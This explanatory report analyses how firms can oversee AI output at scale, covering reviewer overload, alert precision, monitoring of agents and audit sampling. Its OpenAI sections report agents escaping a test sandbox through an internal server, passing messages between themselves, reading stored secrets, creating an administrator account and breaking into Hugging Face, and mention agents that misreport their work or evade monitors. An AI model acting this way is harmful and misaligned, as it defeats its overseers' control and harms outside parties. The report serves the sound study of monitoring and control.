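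Queues become long before requests reach the limit, because requests don't arrive evenly. A reviewer who needs 72 seconds per case can handle 50 an hour. If requests arrive at random and the length of reviews also varies at random, the average time from request to decision is 1/(50 − a) hours, where a is the number of requests per hour. This is 2.4 minutes at 25 requests an hour, 12 minutes at 45, and an hour at 49. At 50 or more, the queue grows without limit.

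A firm that wants quick live approval therefore has to pay for reviewers who are idle some of the time. If it keeps them fully occupied, agents will wait, and someone will be tempted to let requests through unread. An audit with a fixed sample doesn't have this problem, since nobody is waiting for the auditor. If the number of outputs doubles while the sample stays at 400, the auditor's workload is the same but coverage falls by half. That fall may go unnoticed because no queue builds up.

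### A company that doubled its output per developer

The best field evidence on overloaded reviewers comes from a software company that used AI to write more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A *pull request* is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month.

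By then, developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total had tripled while the share with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

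The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had time for a fixed number of detailed reviews and to have handled most of the extra work by approving it.

A reviewer may approve silently because an AI tool has already made the comment they would have made, so a silent approval isn't necessarily careless. The study included no seeded tests, so it can't show whether the reviewers' detection rate fell. It is good evidence about overload and coverage, but it doesn't test Turan's fatigue curve.

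The waiting times look much like those of an overfull queue. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests took increasingly long during 2025, reaching a peak of more than about 66 hours from first commit to merging. Times fell in early 2026 because more changes bypassed this queue through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers had not caught up. Among the pull requests that still got a human comment, the slowest tenth took more than 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in volume. He and colleagues caution that these monthly figures are noisy and that the timing alone doesn't prove the cause.

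Whether skipping human review did any damage depends on which changes skipped it. Turan's model suggests that sending people fewer changes can help if they still get most of the risky ones. The study doesn't establish whether the company's automatic route selected changes well. He and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and track the code that people no longer review.

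Many agent-written changes in open-source projects also go unreviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Agents also wrote 72% of the review comments there. Maintainers may have looked at some changes without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody examined is probably lower than 61%.

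Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code and that people write fewer review comments per line. Comments per line are an imperfect measure of attention, because AI tools may use more lines to do the same work. Still, Bodkin and colleagues argue plausibly that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They propose that independent auditors select some contributions and question the people responsible for them, without AI assistance, to find out whether they understand the work. If they don't, development of that contribution would stop until they do.

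### What a flat revert rate shows

If the thinner reviews at He and colleagues' company had let through many more bad changes, developers should have had to open more *reverts*, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. But the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and it didn't rise for individual developers after they started using AI. In the weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers opened more bug fixes but also more new features, and the difference between the two increases was well within what chance could produce.

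This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If unreviewed changes had regularly broken the product, someone would have noticed and undone them.

It is much weaker evidence that human review was unnecessary. A revert happens only after someone has discovered a problem, and fewer people were now looking. Security holes, and code that works but is hard to maintain, can remain unreverted for years. Developers can also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. At April 2026 usage levels, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times and all pull requests 1.8 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old defects or new ones.

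A moderate increase in bad changes could also be hard to detect in the overall revert rate. Suppose developers eventually revert 1% of the changes that a person has reviewed and 1.5% of those that nobody has (both figures are invented). Although unreviewed changes are 50% more likely to be reverted, raising their share from 11% to 32% increases the overall rate by only about a tenth, from 1.06% to 1.16%. A small improvement elsewhere could easily cancel that increase.

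The revert rate also doesn't link each revert to the change it undid, so it can't show whether unreviewed changes went wrong more often than reviewed ones. Even if both went wrong equally often, that could be because the AI tools caught what people used to catch, because the company let only safe changes skip review, or because human reviewers had never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts.

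The company could find out more by having experienced developers closely examine two random samples of merged changes, one that people had reviewed and one that no person had, without telling them which changes were which. The difference in serious defects between the samples would give a better idea of how many more human review would have caught. The company would still have to allow for differences in the kinds of change in each sample.

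## What happens when software screens everything and people see only the alerts

A firm can have software examine every output and show people only the ones it flags. This goes further than what the company that doubled its output per developer did.

With AI agents, a program first logs what each agent does. Another program, often a language model, gives every session a risk score, and a score above a set threshold produces an alert. A person looks at the alert and decides whether something is wrong. If so, someone has to stop the agent or repair the damage. Harm can slip through at each step, so the identity from the beginning of the report needs more factors:

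harmful sessions stopped = harmful sessions × share logged × share flagged × share recognised × share stopped in time

Each share is a fraction of the sessions remaining after the previous step. The share logged multiplied by the share flagged gives the coverage of harmful outputs, and the share recognised is the reviewers' detection rate.

Suppose 100 sessions are harmful and the firm logs them all (these figures are invented). The screening software flags 90, reviewers recognise 80% of those as harmful, and the firm responds in time to three quarters of the 72 they recognise, so it stops 54. If the software flagged 99, the firm would stop about 59. Responding in time to all 72 would help more, even if the software still flagged only 90.

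### Why most alerts are false

Those 100 harmful sessions may be among 1,000,000. If the screen has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags 90 harmful sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Reviewers get 10,089 alerts, of which 90 are real, so alert precision is 0.9%, or about one in 112.

| Screen | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Alerts | Alert precision |
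|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 90%, 1% false alarms | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| Detects 99%, 1% false alarms | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 | 1.0% |
| Detects 90%, 0.1% false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8.3% |
| Detects 70%, 0.1% false alarms | 70 | 1,000 | 1,070 | 6.5% |

At 400 cases a day, one reviewer would need about 25 working days to check the alerts in the first row, compared with 2,500 days to read every session. If the false-alarm rate were ten times lower, checking the alerts would take under three days, and one alert in 12 would be real. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would find nine more harmful sessions but barely change the share of alerts that are real, because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1.

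A firm can also reduce false alarms by raising the screen's threshold. If the scores follow the bell curves described earlier, the screen in the first row has a d′ of 3.6. Raising its threshold until it flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions lowers its detection rate from 90% to about 70%, as in the last row. To keep detecting 90% at that false-alarm rate, the firm would need a better screen, with a d′ of about 4.4.

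The higher threshold can still be the right choice. A team with time to review 1,070 alerts would reach 70 harmful sessions with the higher threshold. If it kept the low threshold and picked 1,070 of the 10,089 alerts at random, it would reach nine or ten. The right choice also depends on how quickly the reviewers tire, as the models of escalation showed.

Screening makes harm less rare in what the reviewer sees, from one session in 10,000 to one alert in 112. Based on the research on rare targets, this should help her notice it, though perhaps not enough, since the radiologists in the hospital study missed many of the planted cancers at a similar base rate.

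Real screens differ widely in their false-alarm rates. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs that check whether the references in scientific papers are genuine, since language models sometimes invent them. It assumes that about 2% of references in a realistic batch are fabricated. The following figures apply the rates it measured for three language models to 10,000 references, 200 of them fabricated.

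| Model | Fabricated references flagged, of 200 | Genuine references flagged, of 9,800 | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 490 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 183 | 1,578 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 182 | 6,880 | 2.6% |

Sonnet and DeepSeek find almost the same number of fabrications, but an editor using DeepSeek would have four times as many references to check. Gemini has the highest precision but misses more than half of the fabrications, so a firm shouldn't choose a screening model on precision alone. Most of the fabricated references in the test were synthetic. The absolute rates also changed considerably with the prompt's wording, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

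Giving the models more information didn't reliably help. When Sonnet could look references up, its false-alarm rate more than tripled, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match, and genuine papers are often missing from any single database. A two-stage screen did much better, with a rule-based program settling the clear cases and passing only the uncertain ones to Sonnet. Together they caught 99% of fabrications with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit because they developed the rule-based program alongside the test.

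A screen's false-alarm rate can also change after the firm has measured it. In the main test, where nearly all the genuine references dated from 2021 to 2023, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of them. It wrongly flagged 76% of genuine references from 2024 and 2025, because it treated unfamiliar references as suspicious. A firm that gives its agents new kinds of work should expect a similar increase and measure the rate again.

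### What too many alerts do to people

Hospitals have long dealt with alerts that are mostly false. *Alarm fatigue* is the term for staff responding slowly, or not at all, because they hear so many alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 times per bed per day. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms that the researchers checked, 89% were false.

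Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital to see how they respond to monitor alarms. No action was needed for 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had heard more of these unnecessary ones in the previous two hours. The study was observational, and nurses whose monitors sound often may also have sicker patients, so part of the delay could come from being busy.

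Doctors treat drug warnings in much the same way. Prescribing software warns them about allergies, duplicate prescriptions and dangerous combinations. In a review of the research, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such warnings.

Like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, a high override rate doesn't show how many mistakes people make. A doctor may override a drug interaction alert because the patient has taken both drugs together for years. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) had experts judge a sample of overrides in outpatient care and found that about half were appropriate. A hospital therefore couldn't fix the problem by forbidding overrides, because that would block the appropriate ones too.

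Reviewers can easily fall into the habit of dismissing alerts unread because dismissal is nearly always correct. In the example with 10,089 alerts, a reviewer who dismissed every one would be right 99.1% of the time. With the tenfold lower false-alarm rate, she would still be right 92% of the time, but about one alert in twelve would be a real problem, instead of one in a hundred or so, which gives her more reason to read them.

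### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI runs a monitor on the coding agents its employees use, and the monitor raises very few alerts. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026) summarises the company's March 2026 post about the system. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the full record of each session, including the agent's written reasoning and all its tool use, and assigns a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. Possible problems go to OpenAI's safety and security teams.

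In about five months, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. Around 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, high-stakes behaviour such as coherent scheming. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, mostly from custom or local setups.

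This is about seven alerts a day, few enough for people to study each one. "Tens of millions" means at least 20 million, so at most one session in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. Even if every alert had been false, the false-alarm rate at that threshold would have been at most about 0.005%, which is 1/200 of the 1% in the example above.

But these figures don't measure how much the monitor misses, because a monitor that never raised an alert would have no false alarms. The threshold may also keep reviewers from seeing a lot of lesser misbehaviour. OpenAI calls it "common" for agents to work around restrictions, misreport what they did or hide their doubts, although each of these affects less than 1% of traffic. If one of them affected 0.1% of traffic, that would be at least 20,000 sessions.

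OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor catches problems is a comparison with employee reports. The monitor flagged every session that employees reported through internal channels, as well as others they would probably have overlooked. This is encouraging, but employees can only report what they notice. Suppose 1,000 sessions are harmful, 100 obviously and 900 subtly (again, invented figures), and employees report 30 of the obvious ones. A monitor that flags all 100 obvious cases and 90 of the subtle ones would catch every reported session and another 160 harmful ones, but would miss 81% of the total.

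The comparison would be weak evidence even if employees noticed subtle and obvious problems equally often, because a monitor that matched all 30 reports could still be missing up to about 10% of harmful sessions. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet measure how many harmful sessions the monitor misses in real traffic. It has begun seeded tests in which an agent tries to slip sabotage into the company's code. The monitor caught every attempt, but OpenAI considers the test unrealistically easy.

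The monitor also reviews actions after they happen, so if an agent deletes cloud storage early in a long session, the alert may come hours later. OpenAI plans to let the monitor block the riskiest actions before they happen, which would make it more like Claude Code's classifier.

### Alerts before the Hugging Face break-in

The figure of less than 0.1% outside the monitor's reach covers only internal coding agents. In July 2026, other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. In a technical report published that August, OpenAI explains that it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran the test in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out through Artifactory, an internal server that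 supplies software packages, and searched Hugging Face for the test's solutions.

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding, not on research work such as this test. Near-complete coverage of coding agents therefore gave no protection against the kind of agent in this test, which was more dangerous because it was practising attacks with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI did have conventional security tools in the research environment, and these raised alerts.

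| Date | What responders learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were scanning the internal network and using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other machines | Advised that the test run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, which had crashed the night before | Took the server offline that day and closed the known holes. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
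| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Someone or something was using Artifactory accounts in unusual ways | Began stopping the test runs at 17:37 UTC |

By 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents were on the internet again. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's account mentions no alert on those days. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found evidence of its own part on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began.

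The alert on 27 June was correct and came two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced it to the right test and worked out that agents were exchanging messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the alert among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff on call let the run continue. The alert may have looked like part of the exercise, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things. Alarm fatigue is another possibility, but OpenAI doesn't report how many other alerts the staff were handling.

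Findings also didn't reach the people who needed them. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet, but as late as 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how significant the messages between agents were.

On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets (such as passwords and access keys), took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud, and created an administrator account for themselves.

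OpenAI has since extended the monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

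That last rule may be the most important change, because it settles what happens when people are unsure. Under the new rule, a run stops unless someone can show that the alert is false, whereas the run on 27 June continued by default. Pausing the runs half an hour after the alert on 19 July would have stopped them about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

The rule works only if severe alerts are fairly precise. With a precision of 0.9%, staff would have to rule out 111 false alerts for each real one, and every alert they couldn't rule out in half an hour would halt legitimate research. People under pressure to keep experiments running might then dismiss alerts too quickly.

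OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate after learning what the agents had done, and it gives no false-alarm rate. Someone would also have had to act on the alert to prevent the break-in.

### A screen that decides how many people look

A Swedish breast screening trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used software more cautiously. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial program gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped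 the radiologists find suspicious areas.

AI support in breast cancer screening reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, and they found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The standard is two readings per woman, so this cut leaves about 1.1. False alarms did not become more common, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

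Radiologists can find more cancers at screening without missing fewer dangerous ones, so the researchers counted *interval cancers*. Doctors diagnose these after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years if the woman has no further screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support (about 82 cases) and 1.76 without (about 93 cases).

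The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The data therefore don't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although headlines have claimed this. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI support was no more than 20% higher, and it narrowly did. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive.

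Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, while 98.5% of healthy women got a normal result in both groups. These percentages correspond to about 338 cancers found at screening with AI support and 262 without it. Radiologists in the AI group found about 76 more cancers, but the group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may well have helped some of the women, but others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them.

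MASAI is good evidence that software can direct radiologists' attention without making screening much worse, and possibly while improving it. We can't tell how much of the benefit came from sorting the mammograms and how much from the help in reading them. The trial isn't evidence for showing people only alerts, because a radiologist still read every mammogram, and a low score only removed the second reading. The equivalent for a service with a million agent sessions would be for one person to read all of them and a second person to read the riskiest, which is the work the firm wanted to avoid.

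### What lies below the threshold

When people see only alerts, they can find out which alerts were false but not what the software missed. The following example compares two invented services that each run 1,000,000 sessions.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of them that the screen flags | 90% | 9% |
| Real alerts | 90 | 90 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | 9,990 |
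| Harmful sessions nobody sees | 10 | 910 |

Reviewers at each service get about 10,000 alerts with a precision of 0.9%. They couldn't tell from their work that service A's screen catches most of the harm and service B's hardly any. If a new kind of failure appeared that service A's screen couldn't recognise, it too could end up catching hardly any of the harm, without any change in the number of alerts.

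Some problems that screening misses are discovered later anyway. A missed breast cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, which is why the Swedish researchers could count interval cancers. Hugging Face noticed that someone had broken into its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents had done it. But a customer may never learn that an agent copied her data, and a subtle error in a report may go unnoticed for years.

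Seeded tests can also measure how often a screen misses failures, but only the kinds of failure someone thought to plant. Developers report that agents can sometimes evade monitors, so the sessions a screen misses may include some that people would most want to see.

Retraining the screening software on reviewers' decisions won't help it catch the harm it misses, because reviewers see only the sessions it flagged. It may learn to raise fewer false alarms, and would then seem to have improved if the firm judged it by precision, the share of alerts that are correct.

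The firm therefore has to have people review some of the sessions that the screen let through. Starting with those just below the threshold will often find misses quickly, since the software already rated them somewhat risky. To have a chance of catching failures that the software scored as ordinary work, the firm also has to draw a random sample from everything below the threshold. A few thousand sessions would probably be enough to find harmful ones at service B, where they make up about one in 1,100 unflagged sessions. A sample of that size would almost certainly find none at service A, where the rate is one in 99,000.

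## How many outputs an audit must sample

The chance that a random sample reveals at least one harmful output depends on the sample size, the base rate and the reviewers' detection rate.

Let p be the base rate and s the detection rate. An output drawn at random leads to a catch only if it is harmful and the reviewer recognises it, which has a probability of p·s. The chance that it doesn't lead to a catch is 1 − p·s, and the chance that none of n outputs does is (1 − p·s)^n. Therefore:

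chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − p·s)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p·s), which is roughly 3/(p·s).

| Base rate | Reviews needed if the reviewer recognises every harmful output | If she recognises 80% | If she recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 37,446 | 59,914 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, reviewers who caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, like Anthropic's testers, would need about 22,000 reviews.

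The formula leaves out the total number of outputs because it assumes that the sample is a small fraction of them. A firm that examines a large share of a small batch needs somewhat fewer reviews than the formula gives. For example, a perfect reviewer would have to examine about 2,590 of a single day's 10,000 actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10 harmful ones.

The reviewer in the running example samples 400 actions a day and recognises 80% of the harmful ones, so she needs about 9.4 days for a 95% chance of catching at least one. The agents carry out about 94 harmful actions in that time. Her first catch takes about three days on average, but a firm that wants to be fairly sure of noticing the problem has to plan for the full 9.4 days.

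### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a reviewer who catches every harmful output examines n random outputs and finds none. If a fraction p of all outputs were harmful, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the harmful fraction, a method called the *rule of three*. If the reviewer catches only a fraction s of harmful outputs, the limit is 3/(n·s).

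If reviewers read a sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions and find none harmful, the upper limit on the harmful rate is 0.1%. At each of the two invented services compared earlier, the screen let through roughly 990,000 sessions, so that limit allows for about 990 harmful ones. Service A has 10 and service B has 910, so the sample can't rule out either situation. To lower the limit to service A's true rate, people would have to read about 297,000 sessions without finding a harmful one, which would take one reviewer about three years at 400 sessions a day.

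### Why a good estimate can prevent little harm

Over 250 working days, the reviewer in the running example examines 100,000 of 2.5 million actions. About 2,500 of the 2.5 million are harmful, and she catches about 80. Dividing her catches by her detection rate gives an estimated 100 harmful actions in her sample, or a base rate of 0.1%, with a 95% range of about 0.08% to 0.12%. This estimate is precise enough to detect a doubling of the rate from one year to the next, but she has caught only 3.2% of the harmful actions.

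If the agents did ten times as much work, her estimate would be just as precise, because precision depends on how many actions she reviews and how many harmful ones she finds. But the share of harmful actions she catches would fall to 0.32%, because she would be reviewing a smaller share of the actions. Similarly, the MIT statistician Barnett (2021) notes in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* that a sample of video views shows roughly how many break YouTube's rules, but can't identify which ones outside the sample do.

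Catching one harmful output can prevent many others when they share a cause that the firm can fix, such as a faulty rule that overcharges ten customers a day.

### Sampling more where harm is likelier

In *stratified sampling*, an auditor divides the outputs into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. She can sample some groups more heavily than others and then use weights to correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

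Suppose the screening software in the running example sorts each day's actions by risk score. As before, the 400 highest-scoring actions include 7 of the 10 harmful ones.

| Risk score | Actions | Harmful actions | Reviews | Weight | Caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 7 | 200 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Medium | 1,600 | 2 | 100 | 16 | 0.1 |
| Low | 8,000 | 1 | 100 | 80 | 0.01 |

The weight is the number of actions that each reviewed action represents. Suppose that in 20 working days the reviewer finds 56 harmful actions in the high-risk group, 2 in the medium-risk group and none in the low-risk group. The weighted total is (56 × 2) + (2 × 16) = 144. Dividing by her 80% detection rate and by 20 days gives an estimate of 9 harmful actions a day, close to the true 10. Without the weights, she would estimate about 91 a day, because she looked mostly where harm was common.

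This allocation catches about nine times as many harmful actions as 400 random reviews and makes the margin of error about 30% smaller. Its weak point is the low-risk group. By the rule of three, if reviewers find nothing in 2,000 reviews there, the group could still have up to about 15 harmful actions a day. Finding just one would raise the month's estimate from 9 a day to 14.

The best allocation depends on what the firm wants. Reviewing all 400 high-risk actions would catch 5.6 harmful ones a day but reveal nothing about the other 9,600 actions. For the most precise estimate, the number of reviews in each group should be proportional to

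number of outputs in the group × √(rate × (1 − rate))

where the rate is the share of the group's outputs that are harmful. This gives 106 reviews to the high-risk group, 114 to the medium-risk group and 180 to the low-risk group, and the reviewer would catch about 1.6 harmful actions a day.

The firm won't know these rates in advance, so it has to start with a guess and adjust. According to Barnett, YouTube adjusts its sample every day, using the rates it found in each group over the previous 90 days. He suggests considering a shorter period, such as 30 days, because a long average can hide a recent change.

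Barnett also tested the method on an invented set of views, 0.2% of which broke the rules. With 4,000 reviews in five groups, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 reviews to be as precise. Dividing the views into nine groups instead of five reduced the standard deviation by only another 4%, so a firm can gain most of the benefit from a few sensible groups.

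An audit can also group outputs by how much damage a mistake would do. A firm might review a larger share of deletions and payments than of calendar entries, even if mistakes are equally common in all three. YouTube samples views rather than videos, so widely watched videos are more likely to be selected. A firm could similarly select payments in proportion to their value to estimate the share of money that went to the wrong place.

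However the outputs are grouped, each one needs a known chance, above zero, of being selected. If the low-risk group gets no reviews, weighting the results can't account for failures there. A kind of failure that nobody predicted will often have a low risk score. YouTube also has a separate group for videos without a score, such as those uploaded very shortly before sampling.

A firm that mainly wants to catch harm can keep its baseline random sample small. If it reviews 380 actions a day from the high-risk group and 20 random actions from the rest, it still catches about 5.3 harmful actions a day. In a working year, it would find only about one harmful action among the 5,000 it reviews at random. These random reviews offer some protection against a large blind spot in the software, but very little against a small one.

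### How YouTube and Meta estimate rule-breaking

YouTube estimates the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, which it calls the Violative View Rate. Reviewers judge thousands of sampled views a day. Google's *Transparency Report* gives a rate of 0.63% to 0.72% for the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08% to 0.09% for the last quarter of 2024.

One day's sample is too small to give a precise estimate. In Barnett's invented example, a single day's estimate has a 95% margin of about ±0.11 percentage points on a rate of 0.2%. Over a 91-day quarter, the margin shrinks to about ±0.011 points, which is close to the ±0.01 that YouTube reported in early 2021. Barnett judged the method statistically sound. Google paid for his assessment, and he didn't have access to the underlying data or examine the quality of the reviewers' decisions.

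Meta calls its version prevalence. It also samples views, and for certain kinds of violations it samples at higher rates where it expects to find more. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook between April and June 2026 were of violent and graphic content that broke the rules.

For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. Its example is a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, or no more than 4 views in 10,000. By the rule of three, a simple random sample would need 7,500 views with no violations to support that limit. Meta cautions that in these cases a change of a few hundredths of a percentage point may not reflect a real one.

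These ranges account for sampling error but not for mistakes in judging the sample. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* acknowledges that YouTube's confidence intervals don't account for reviewer quality. Meta may have two people judge a sampled view and a third settle any disagreement, but its figures still depend on how reviewers apply the rules. In late 2025, Instagram's estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives largely the same reason for increases in several categories the quarter before.

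The Instagram estimate moved by more than the width of either range, so someone who relied on the ranges would have concluded that users were seeing more nudity. A firm that retrains its reviewers can avoid this mistake by having them judge a few hundred of the previous quarter's outputs again. If they now call more of the same outputs harmful, their standard has changed.

Policy changes and data errors can also change estimates. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised YouTube's rate in 2025. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) records that Meta revised its third-quarter 2020 estimate for violent content on Facebook from 0.05–0.06% to about 0.07%, above the original range.

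YouTube's rate also excludes spam and live streams, and Meta's excludes private conversations. The definition of harm can make an even bigger difference. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* estimates that 12% of the YouTube content it sampled was false or misleading. That is more than 100 times YouTube's own rate, but both figures can be right, because Science Feedback sampled only content on selected topics of public interest and a misleading video doesn't necessarily break YouTube's rules.

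### Combining software's labels with people's

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. In those reports, the estimate for nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the drop to language models that found more violations, but the new way of measuring may also have contributed.

Software can label every output cheaply, while people can label only a few but may be more accurate. *Prediction-powered inference*, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. Software labels all the outputs, people label a random sample, and the difference between them on the sample corrects the software's overall rate:

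estimated rate = software's rate on all outputs + (people's rate on the sample − software's rate on the sample)

Suppose a firm wants to know what share of 100,000 chatbot replies are rude (the figures are invented). Its software labels 5.5% of them rude. In a random sample of 1,000, people label 53 replies rude and the software labels 58. The software's rate in the sample is 0.5 percentage points higher than the people's, so the firm subtracts 0.5 points from 5.5% and estimates that 5.0% of all the replies are rude. If the people and the software disagree about 15 of the 1,000 replies, the 95% margin is about ±0.8 percentage points, compared with ±1.4 for the human labels alone. Without the software, the firm would need more than three times as many human labels for the same precision.

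The method helps much less when harm is rare, because the software's false alarms can far outnumber the harmful sessions. When the screen has a false-alarm rate of 1% and one session in 10,000 is harmful, false alarms are about 100 times as common as harmful sessions, and the estimate's margin of error would be about ten times as wide as if the firm had ignored the software. A later version by Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic, called PPI++, avoids most of this loss of precision by giving less weight to uninformative software labels. But if the human sample contains no harmful session that the software missed, neither version can show that such sessions exist.

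Both versions also assume the human labels are correct. If people overlook a fifth of the rude replies and never call a polite one rude, the estimate will settle around 4% when the true rate is 5%. Having the software label another million replies would only narrow the range around 4%.

False alarms by people distort the estimate even more when harm is rare. If f is the reviewers' false-alarm rate, the share of outputs they call harmful is

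p·s + (1 − p)·f

If 0.1% of outputs are harmful, and reviewers catch 80% of those but also flag 1% of harmless outputs, they will call 1.08% of outputs harmful, almost 11 times the true share. The firm could subtract the expected false alarms, but if it assumed a false-alarm rate of 1% when the true rate was 0.9%, its corrected estimate would be below zero. Having a second person check every output the first calls harmful is safer, and at 400 reviews a day it adds only about four checks.

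Missed harm needs a different correction, because nobody rechecks the outputs that the first reviewer passed. The firm can estimate the detection rate with seeded tests and divide the observed harm rate by it, as in the running example. If the seeded items are easier to spot than real failures, the corrected estimate will still be too low.

### How lawyers check what they have discarded

Lawyers face a similar problem when they have to hand over relevant documents in a lawsuit. A large case can involve millions of emails, so lawyers often train software to sort them, then read only those it marks as relevant. To estimate how many relevant documents they have missed, they read a random sample of the ones they set aside. This is an *elusion test*, and the elusion rate is the share of set-aside documents that are relevant.

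Suppose lawyers find 50,000 relevant documents and discard 900,000 others. They read 3,000 of the discarded documents and find that 15 are relevant, an elusion rate of 0.5%. They have therefore probably missed about 4,500 relevant documents and found 92% of the total. Allowing for chance, they may have found anywhere from 87% to 95%.

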